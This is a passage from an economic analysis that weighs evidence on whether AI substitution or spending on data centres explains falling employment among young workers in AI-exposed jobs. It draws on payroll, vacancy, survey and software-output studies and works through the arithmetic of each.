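Both kinds of score describe occupations, not particular employers, so recruiters at a firm that has never bought an AI tool get the same score as recruiters at a firm where software screens every application. By the GPT-4 ratings, the most exposed fifth of occupations includes jobs as different as customer service agent, accountant, software developer, human resources specialist and chief executive.

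### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 ratings and measured the change in employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

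Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 jobs they started with, the exposed occupations had 89 left, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had by growing at the same rate as the others. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large gap among them hardly changes the total.

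Some of the details point to AI. Young workers' employment fell furthest behind in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, and did not fall behind where people use it as a helper. The gap also extends beyond the technology industry. Leaving out technology firms narrows the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from about 19 percentage points to 17, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes it.

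Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation also weakens the case, cutting the gap roughly in half, from 18 points to 9 in the researchers' main sample for this test. They treat the two figures as a range. A degree may be the reason that AI affects a job, because generative AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks. But graduates may also have had a hard time for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

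The gap is also much larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was over 20 points in both sources. The results differ most in education, health and public administration. The national shortfall is probably well below 19%, but the ADP figures look reliable for the industries closest to the recent layoffs.

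### What firm-time fixed effects remove

Comparing occupations across the whole sample can make trouble at particular firms look like an effect of AI. If young programmers tend to work at firms that stopped all hiring, while young care workers tend to work at hospitals that kept growing, employment of the programmers will fall relative to that of the care workers, regardless of what AI can do.

Firm-time fixed effects correct for this. For each firm, exposure group and month, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate

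log(expected employment) = *α* + *β* + *γ*

The first term, *α*, is the usual size of that group at that firm. The second, *β*, varies by firm and month but is the same for all groups within a firm, so it absorbs any change that affects them equally. *γ* is the growth of an exposed group relative to the least exposed group since November 2022. If the number of young staff at a firm falls by 10% in every group, *β* falls and *γ* stays at zero. If it falls by 15% in the exposed group and 10% in the least exposed group, *γ* corresponds to a relative decline of about 6%.

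These controls make the gap much smaller. The table shows the approximate difference in employment growth by June 2026 between workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations and those in the least exposed fifth.

| | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | −19% | −16% |
| Firm-time fixed effects | −7% | −11% |
| Firm-time fixed effects, firms with many young workers | −5% (could be chance) | −12% |

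More than half of the gap for the most exposed jobs seems to come from differences between firms, although the samples differ somewhat between rows. Exposed young people were more likely to work at firms that hired less overall. With the controls, the most exposed fifth also did better than the next fifth, though this difference could be due to chance. If exposure were driving the losses, we would expect the most exposed fifth to do worse.

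The estimates have also changed a lot between versions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% decline with firm controls in November 2025. By August 2026, after the researchers had improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, the decline for the most exposed fifth was less than half as large. They now present the raw 19% figure first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that this sensitivity raises questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

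Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that, with these controls, the gap becomes statistically significant only in 2024. That date comes from the November 2025 version of the paper, and the estimates have shrunk since then, so the date may have changed too. Even if 2024 is right, it doesn't favour substitution over reallocation, because by then AI tools had improved and the big technology companies were spending much more on data centres.

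### Budget cuts that fall on exposed roles

Firm-time fixed effects remove the effect of a budget cut only if it falls evenly on the groups that the researchers compare. Suppose the change in a group's employment has three parts. One is the change common to the whole firm, which the controls remove. Another is the effect of AI, *b* for each unit of exposure. The last is the effect of any extra budget cut aimed at that group, *d* for each unit of the cut. Researchers with no data on budgets have to leave the last part out, and their estimate becomes

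estimated effect of exposure = *b* + *d* × *g*

Here *g* is how much larger the budget cut is, within the same firm, for each extra unit of exposure. Econometricians call *d* × *g* omitted-variable bias. A firm-wide freeze has a *g* of zero, so it does not bias the estimate. If managers cut exposed roles hardest, *g* is positive, and *d* is negative because cuts reduce employment, so the estimate overstates the employment loss from AI.

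A hypothetical firm has 100 young workers in exposed roles, such as recruiters and junior developers, and 100 in roles that AI can't do, such as equipment technicians. The table shows four things that might happen to it.

| What happens | Exposed jobs lost | Other jobs lost | Measured effect of exposure | True effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut spread evenly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget cut on exposed roles only | 20 | 0 | −20% | 0 |
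| AI takes over a fifth of the exposed work | 20 | 0 | −20% | −20% |
| AI and a budget cut together | 20 | 4 | −16% | −4% |

The budget cuts in the first two rows eliminate the same number of jobs, but the fixed effects remove only the cut in the first row. The second and third rows look identical in payroll data, though the firm in the second row is moving money and the firm in the third is replacing people. In the last row, AI eliminates 4 exposed jobs, while the budget cut eliminates 16 exposed jobs and 4 others. The budget cut therefore eliminates 12 more exposed jobs than other jobs, so the estimate is −4 − 12 = −16, four times the true effect.

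Managers have reasons unrelated to AI to cut in this way. A firm that slows its hiring for any reason needs fewer recruiters, who are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. A company short of cash can save money by cutting junior developers on a product that won't earn any for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their firm controls would not account for characteristics of an occupation that are unrelated to AI and reduce hiring.

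The bias in an average estimate also depends on how many firms cut this way. For 20% budget cuts to exposed roles to produce the whole 7% gap in the earlier table, the firms making them would have to employ about 35% of the young workers in those roles. The few companies building data centres on a large scale employ far fewer than that. Most other firms spend too little on AI to need such cuts, and the raw gap remains large without technology firms. Reallocation to AI infrastructure therefore can't explain most of the national pattern, but it could account for much of a similar gap in a study of large technology companies alone. Selective cuts for other reasons, such as sending junior work abroad, could affect many more firms.

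Comparing age groups gives some protection against the bias. A company that cuts its recruiting department should lose experienced recruiters as well as new ones, yet the gap for older workers is close to zero. But a company can also save money by leaving vacancies in exposed departments unfilled, which would reduce employment most among the young. The group aged 22 to 25 covers only four years, so roughly a quarter of its members leave it every year by turning 26. Without new hires it shrinks fast, while the group aged 41 to 49 keeps gaining colleagues who turn 41. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered a related explanation, that a general hiring slowdown hurts exposed jobs most because more of their workers start after college. They found similar gaps among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. This is evidence against a general slowdown as the explanation, but it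 doesn't rule out a hiring freeze aimed at exposed departments.

The contrast between tasks people hand to AI and tasks where AI assists them is harder to explain by capital reallocation, because a finance chief looking for savings has little reason to consider that distinction when cutting jobs. Reallocation could still produce the contrast by accident if the tasks people hand over tend to belong to junior or support staff.

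A direct test would add each firm's capital spending to the regression and check whether exposed jobs shrink more where spending is rising. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so the researchers can't match the firms to company accounts. But the data include salaries, so the researchers could check whether equally well-paid jobs that AI can't do shrank as much at the same firm.

### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

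If AI caused the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs, the two groups should have been on similar paths before AI arrived. Several studies have found that the gap was already growing, which economists call a pre-trend.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment-insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each state and broad occupational group was claiming benefits. This probability is usually much lower in AI-exposed occupations than in, for example, construction. The gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the probability in exposed occupations levelled off after the release. In the paper's regressions, rising interest rates accounted for most of the change.

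The unemployment insurance records have only 22 broad occupational groups, and new graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim benefits. To cover graduates, Frank and colleagues analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models handle well had shorter job searches than other graduates. One would expect longer searches if AI had made their skills worthless, though stronger students may simply choose those courses.

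Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Liberty Street Economics compared vacancies in occupations scoring at least 0.2 on Anthropic's observed-use measure with vacancies in other occupations. Vacancies in the exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If AI were gradually taking over the work, the gap should have kept growing.

In payroll data, young workers' jobs in the most exposed occupations kept losing ground after the pandemic boom had reversed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and took exposed jobs well below their 2018–19 position, where a simple correction for overhiring should have stopped.

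The 2018–19 level is not necessarily normal for exposed jobs, however, and something other than AI may have kept reducing their number. Meng and Chen point to similar relative declines among young workers during and after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. The US economy has not been in recession since 2022, but hiring has been slow.

Reallocation explains a decline that began in early 2022 no better than substitution does, since the decline started before both ChatGPT and the surge in data-centre spending. Either could explain the later widening.

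Investment in AI could also widen the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations even if no exposed worker lost their job. Construction is among the least exposed occupations, and Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have created hundreds of thousands of construction jobs. Those jobs raise employment in the comparison group, so an exposure study would correctly find that exposed occupations had fallen behind, but the cause would be data-centre construction.

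### The Yale Budget Lab's null results

Brookings reports that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations across the whole economy, rather than in one age group, for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI changed little, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

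The researchers said that their method could miss a small fire on the stove but "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had cut nearly 50,000 jobs by July 2026. Even if all those jobs were American, they would be about 0.03% of national employment, a loss small enough for the method to miss. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the results about why those companies cut staff.

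Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, ran a similar test for the summer of 2026, when AI use at work was more widespread. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed did not change the result.

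Meng and Chen asked how large job losses from AI could be without studies like these detecting them. Workers still use AI for only a small part of their hours, so a real effect could easily be smaller than the margin of error. People nevertheless often conclude from such studies that AI has not eliminated jobs.

Meng and Chen start from surveys in which workers report using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours by doing so. Over the dates that match the Budget Lab's comparison, each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours. Meng and Chen use "full conversion" to mean that employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts. In that case, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each percentage point of work time spent using AI.

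They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with official survey data and found that the largest fall in employment the data allow is 0.39 on the same scale. Because this is above 0.36, the result can't exclude full conversion. In an occupation where people spend 10% of their time using AI, full conversion would eliminate roughly 3.6% of jobs, and the data are consistent with any loss from zero to about 3.9%. The researchers did the same with a comparison by Bharat Chandar, one of the Canaries researchers, and found a bound of 0.45, above the full-conversion benchmark of 0.35.

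If employers converted savings of 1.4% to 2.2% of hours into job cuts across a private workforce of 136 million, 1.9 to 3 million jobs would disappear, roughly 9 to 14 times the 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs Goldman Sachs has counted. A null result is therefore compatible with job losses far larger than those employers have announced.

Meng and Chen's bound depends on several assumptions, including that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score and that employment responds to that time in the same way everywhere. If AI time rose just over 10% more steeply with exposure than they assume, the same data would rule out full conversion. Their rough estimate across 22 groups of occupations is much less steep than proportional, which would make the null results weaker still, but they warn that this estimate is not conclusive. They also made some of their choices after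 seeing the results.

The bound applies to any cause of job loss that rises with exposure, including selective budget cuts and anticipatory layoffs. Under the same assumptions, it implies that employers across the economy are unlikely to have cut many more exposed jobs than the time AI saves would justify, though individual companies could have.

### Junior software vacancies

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compares demand for different experience levels within the same occupation, to avoid comparing very different occupations. It uses a near-complete set of American online job advertisements from the data company Lightcast. In the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for software developers with up to three years' experience fell by 14% to 15% relative to those asking for four years or more. The relative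 fall was smaller in other computing jobs and absent in mechanical engineering, which is much less exposed to AI.

The comparison removes causes that affect junior and senior developers equally, such as a general slump in software, but not causes that affect juniors more. Many technology companies were laying people off in 2023, so employers could easily hire experienced developers and had less reason to train beginners. Mechanical engineering had no comparable slump, so it can't show how a slump without AI would have affected junior hiring.

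Junior vacancies can also fall by 15% relative to senior ones without any fall in total vacancies. Westby and colleagues found that employers were asking for more experience within the same job titles. Suppose a market has 100 junior and 100 senior vacancies, and employers raise the requirement on 8 of the junior ones from two years to four. There are now 92 junior and 108 senior vacancies, a relative fall of 15%, but the total is still 200. Fewer jobs are open to beginners, even though companies want just as many developers.

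Liberty Street Economics, also using Lightcast data, found no clear divergence between junior and senior vacancies across all highly exposed occupations. Software developers make up only part of that group, so the software result may be specific to software, where AI tools took over routine work early. The result may also depend on defining a junior job by years of experience, since Liberty Street Economics used Lightcast's own junior and senior labels instead.

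Reallocation to data centres probably did not cause this decline, because most of the growth in spending came after the 12 months the study covers. The decline was larger among big firms, as one would expect if they adopted AI sooner, but big technology companies were also the ones correcting the pandemic hiring boom.

### Hiring and layoffs

Most of these effects come through hiring. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separations fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed, while a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were not leaving their jobs faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones, which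 raises unemployment even without more layoffs.

Layoffs can rise while total separations fall, and the payroll records wouldn't show it because they don't distinguish people who quit from people the firm dismissed. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers used to quit each year and 3 lost their jobs. If 14 now quit and 6 lose their jobs, separations have fallen from 23 to 20 while layoffs have doubled. This could happen when few employers are hiring, because workers are then less likely to quit.

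Most people in the recent technology layoffs are also outside the age group in which exposed jobs fell behind unexposed ones. Companies such as Meta and Oracle employ many people in their thirties and forties, and the payroll data show no gap between exposed and unexposed jobs at those ages. A layoff of 8,000 people is about 0.2% of the payroll sample, which is too small to notice even if the company were an ADP client.

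A hiring slowdown alone isn't a sign of substitution. Meta's 6,000 unfilled roles look largely like reallocation, while any hiring that Bank of America avoids because AI writes code would be substitution. Both would appear in these studies as fewer young people starting work in exposed jobs.

Unemployment claims measure layoffs more directly, because most people who file them have lost a job rather than quit. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) work with California's employment department to track these claims in the state. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the team's evidence suggests higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees. Because Meta and Alphabet are based in California, the state's layoffs could include more cuts by companies building data centres than layoffs in most other states do.

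## Studies of firms and programmers that use AI

Exposure scores can't show which employers use AI, but other researchers have measured that directly, which allows a sharper test of the two explanations. If AI substitution causes job cuts, companies that use AI more should cut more jobs, whereas if capital reallocation causes them, the larger cuts should come at companies with larger infrastructure budgets, even those whose own staff hardly use AI.

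| | Company builds data centres | Company builds none |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI heavily | Both explanations predict cuts | Only substitution predicts cuts |
| Staff use AI little | Only reallocation predicts cuts | Neither predicts cuts |

Almost all the studies so far compare firms in the right-hand column.

### Job cuts reported to the Census Bureau

The largest survey of AI use comes from the US Census Bureau. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and early 2026. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing, and AI had reduced employment at only 2%. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

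Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report falls in employment if they used AI in more functions or made more "operational investment" in it. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between such falls and employees' own use of AI for tasks such as writing.

This makes sense if AI replaces people only after a firm reorganises around it. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot saves some time, but the firm can't cut a job until it has combined many such savings. The link with investment would also fit firms cutting payroll to pay for AI. But firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially, so a shortage of money is a less likely reason for the cuts. At an ordinary firm, operational investment probably pays for fitting AI into the business, not for data centres. The results are correlations, and a firm that already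 planned to shrink might have bought AI to cope with fewer people.

The 2% figure is a share of firms, not jobs, and cuts seem more common at big companies. In S&P Global's worldwide business survey, the share of large enterprises reporting AI-related job reductions was 8 points higher than the share reporting gains. S&P Global also found that 994 of the 1,200 big listed companies in one of its indices had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Data-centre spending is unlikely to explain declines this widespread, because few of those companies build data centres, and AI is unlikely to explain them either.

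An earlier generation of AI gives some idea of what happens when firms both use AI and invest in it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* studies American manufacturers using data for 2017 and 2021. Using industrial AI led them to invest more in robots and shed workers, while their productivity and profits fell in the short run. Poor results soon after a layoff therefore don't rule out that AI replaced the workers.

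### Hiring at firms that adopt AI

Firms can also use AI to avoid hiring, which a question about job cuts may miss. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board followed online vacancies at 1,053,991 American firms from September 2023 to November 2025. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier ads that asked for AI or machine-learning skills. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that adoption raised job postings by 0.04% to 0.13% in 2025 and that the effect had vanished a year after adoption. They call these "precisely-estimated null effects".

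The precision comes from the huge number of firms, but it doesn't help if the measure misses most AI use. Only 5.5% of firms advertised for AI skills in 2025. A firm that gives every programmer a coding assistant but never mentions AI in its job advertisements would be counted as a non-adopter. As a check, Liu and Webber used the Census Bureau's adoption rates for 72 industries instead. They again found no decline, but the margins of error were wide enough that postings could have fallen by about 4% in an industry with average adoption.

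Liu and Webber also counted all vacancies together, and they accept that some occupations could have suffered while firms moved their hiring elsewhere.

Danish data allow a more direct comparison of employers that encourage chatbot use with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including software development, customer support and accounting. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Within an occupation, a firm's age, size and productivity explained almost none of the variation in whether it did, so the two groups were unusually comparable.

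Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment at Danish workplaces that encouraged AI changed no differently from employment at others. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings and hours. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, as it has in American payroll data, but it fell no more at the workplaces that encouraged AI, which counts against AI use as the cause. Employers that hadn't adopted AI might still have hired fewer beginners because they expected to need fewer, which would be the hiring equivalent of an anticipatory layoff.

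The result is less decisive than it looks, because people also used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. About 41% of workers there had tried one at work, against 93% where the employer encouraged use, bought a chatbot and provided training. At the workplaces that did all three, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, which adds up to at least 2.5% of all working time there. Workers elsewhere saved some time too. Even if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, the difference in employment between the two groups of workplaces might have been about 2%, close to the smallest effect the study could detect. Employers don't seem to have done this, since 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

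An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. It found that junior employment declined sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. The study identified adopters by the AI skills listed in their job advertisements. A firm that advertises for people with these skills has probably begun to reorganise its work, whereas a Danish employer that encourages chatbots may have changed very little. In the Census results, too, cuts were associated with AI in the firm's operations and not with employees' own use. Liu and Webber used a similar measure of adoption and found no decline, but they did not separate junior vacancies from senior ones.

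The Danish records also end in December 2024, before coding agents could work alone for long, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the tools behind the claims companies made in 2026.

### Firms that pay for AI

Payments show which firms have gone beyond experimenting. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) used records from Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills, to see when 21,559 American firms began paying for AI. It matched those records with headcounts that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months.

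The heaviest-spending third of adopters had 10.2% more staff over the following two years than firms that would adopt later and spend about as heavily. Their entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Headcount at the other adopters did not change noticeably.

This is evidence against the idea that every dollar spent on AI comes out of payroll. It is much weaker evidence that AI created the jobs, because the firms that bought the most AI were already growing fast. The median heavy spender had grown its staff by 8.9% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of adopters and under 10% of the other firms, and a start-up that has just raised money will buy software and hire people at the same time.

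Kharazian and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing adopters only with later adopters. That removed much of the difference, but heavy spenders' headcount still differed significantly from the comparison firms' in three of the 11 months checked before adoption. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media. Headcount there rose by 13.4%, with no sign of a difference before adoption.

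The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Heavy spenders averaged 27 employees and spent $34 per employee a month on AI, or about $11,000 a year per firm. Two years after adoption, the estimated gain in headcount was 57%, or about 15 people, whose salaries would total nearly $2 million a year. AI may have helped these firms grow, but success that paid for both the tools and the staff is a more natural explanation for most of a gain that large.

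In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) found clearer signs of substitution in Ramp's records by looking at spending on freelancers. He studied firms that bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

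The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. Firms in the next quartile spent about 30 cents more. These ratios help distinguish substitution from capital reallocation. A firm that cuts freelancers to free money for AI should spend roughly a dollar more on AI for each dollar it saves. If AI does the freelancers' work cheaply, the extra spending should be far smaller, as it was here.

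But some of the drop might have happened without AI. Stevens grouped firms by how much they spent on freelancers in one quarter of 2022. A firm with an unusually large freelance bill in one quarter will often have a smaller one later. The heaviest users of freelancers had also spent more on them in late 2021, so their spending may already have been falling. He adds that firms could be hiring other people to run their AI systems, so the result doesn't show that total demand for labour fell.

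Freelancers are a natural place for AI substitution to begin, because a firm can stop buying their work without paying severance or announcing anything. The lost work would not appear in layoff counts, and most of it would not appear in payroll records.

### What AI does to programmers' output

Programmers are the group closest to the recent technology layoffs, and software tools record their work in detail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can check before it becomes part of the product.

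The company reached the target in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase did not come from individual developers' use of AI. By comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

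The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that the company later reversed stayed about the same. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

Code review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while AI tools reviewed 84%. If less careful review lets in faults that surface years later, the gain in output will be smaller than it now appears.

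The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, much more than the number per developer, which implies that the number of people submitting code rose by nearly half. Some of the additional people were probably managers, whose output rose more than anyone else's after they adopted AI. The company had doubled output per developer but showed no sign of using the gain to employ fewer developers.

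*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code written with AI becomes finished software. It combines activity on the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for over 100,000 programmers. Each adopter is matched with a similar programmer from one year earlier, since many programmers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

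The gains were smaller for work closer to the user. With all three kinds of tool, programmers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (packaged versions of their software). Since mid-2025, developers have added more new apps to most of the big marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI has not replaced, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They measure how easily AI can substitute for this work with the *elasticity of substitution*. The higher the elasticity, the more AI-written code can make up for less human effort, while at zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort to match. Their estimate of 0.25 is close to zero, so extra code adds little without more human effort.

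A simplified version of their model shows what an elasticity of 0.25 means. Suppose code and human effort matter equally, and the amount of human effort stays fixed. Output is then

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it much further. To release much more software, a firm also needs AI that can review and test code and decide what to build, or more people who can.

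### How many jobs AI could replace

These productivity gains give a rough estimate of how many programmers a firm could do without. If each programmer produces 30% more, the firm needs only 1/1.3, or 77%, as many programmers for the same output. The table applies this calculation to each measure.

| Measure of output | Rise per programmer | Programmers no longer needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
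| Saved code changes on GitHub | 180% | 64% |
| Pull requests at one company, simple comparison | 109% | 52% |
| Projects on GitHub | 50% | 33% |
| Pull requests at one company, main estimate | 46% | 32% |
| Releases on GitHub | 30% | 23% |
| Pull requests at one company, lowest estimate | 14% | 12% |

Releases are the best, though imperfect, guide for most employers because customers pay for software, not code. The GitHub data come mainly from public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. He and colleagues consider their company an unusually good setting for AI and treat its gains as an upper limit for the industry.

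Based on the releases figure, a company whose staff are half programmers could cut about 12% of its staff and ship as much as before. Meta's 10% cut in May 2026 is smaller than that, and its 36% rise in features reaching users is close to the GitHub result. Substitution is therefore a possible explanation for a cut of Meta's size, though not necessarily the true one. Block's 40% cut is much larger. If Block cut only programmers and they were half its staff, it would have to lose 80% of them, and each one left would have to do the work of five. AI can also replace other staff, such as support agents, but probably not enough of them to explain the rest of the cut.

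Whether employers make such cuts depends on whether they have a use for more software. Use of new apps has been flat, which suggests that extra software may not bring many extra customers and makes a smaller team more attractive. The company that He and colleagues studied did the opposite, and employers generally seem to have done the same, because developer vacancies in the United States have risen since early 2025.

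The same study shows that AI costs little compared with what it can save. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer a month on one AI coding tool, or about $10,000 a year, 25 times what Ramp's heavy spenders paid per employee. At that rate, a firm with 100 programmers who cost $200,000 each would pay about $1 million a year for the tool, the cost of five programmers. A 46% gain in output would let the firm do the same work with about 32 fewer programmers. Paying for AI could therefore explain about five job cuts at such a firm, while the gain in output could explain about 32.

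Programmers are an extreme case. Executives across the economy told the Atlanta Fed they expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years, which would be about 1.6 million private-sector jobs. They also expected it to raise productivity by 2.25%, so they planned to use part of the gain to produce more. If they are right, either AI will replace a much larger share of programmers than of workers in general, or employers will not make most of the potential cuts in programming.

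### Why results for AI users may not apply to the builders

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent a combined $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.3% of American GDP, according to TechInformed. These companies have little weight in studies of AI users. Even if all five answered the Census survey, they would account for only five of 117,000 responses. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data are small firms, and He and colleagues studied a company that pays for its AI tools and builds no data centres.

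The builders also face different financial pressure. The business-software company's AI bill was about 5% of what its programmers might cost, so it could pay for AI without much concern for payroll. Meta, by contrast, spends far more on capital than on its whole payroll. So evidence that ordinary firms don't trade jobs for AI doesn't show that builders don't.

The evidence on substitution may not apply to the builders either. They employ many programmers, often have the newest tools first, and can run them on their own chips. In a study cited by He and colleagues, 16,223 Microsoft engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Substitution could thus be stronger at the builders than at ordinary firms. If so, a null result for ordinary firms would be weak evidence about them.

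The builders' heavy use of AI also leaves the bottom-left cell of the first table almost empty. If the companies that build the most also use the most AI, comparing builders with all other firms will mix the effects of AI substitution with those of capital reallocation.

### Comparing heavy users with builders

The most useful comparison would be between companies that build data centres and companies whose staff use AI about as heavily but which rent it, such as banks, insurers, payments companies and some software makers. Within each company, researchers would compare two kinds of employee who cost about the same, one whose work AI can do and one whose work it can't. Programmers and salespeople who visit customers might be a suitable pair. Technicians would be unsuitable because building data centres creates work for them.

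The invented figures below show how this would separate the causes. They give the share of jobs cut over two years.

| | Programmers | Field salespeople | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users that rent their AI | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Builders | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Difference | 6 points | 6 points | |

In this example, both groups cut programmers' jobs by 8 points more than salespeople's, as substitution should produce. The builders cut both kinds of job by 6 points more than the companies that rent their AI, which looks like reallocation. The remaining 4% cut, which salespeople's jobs took even at the companies that rent, would come from causes such as overhiring.

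The answer would be less clear if the builders cut 24% of programmers and 10% of salespeople. The extra cuts among programmers could mean that the builders had better AI tools that replaced more of them, or that managers targeted programmers to save money. Records of AI use could help distinguish these explanations. If programmers at the builders neither used AI more nor gained more from it than programmers at the other companies, budgets would be the more likely reason.

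Researchers would have to choose the companies based on their AI use and investment before the layoffs began, for example in 2024. Choosing them from headlines would fill the group of heavy AI users with companies such as Block, which attracted attention because its cuts were so deep, and leave out heavy users that cut nobody. The heavy users and the builders should also have hired at similar rates during the pandemic, or the builders' cuts could reflect a larger surplus of staff.

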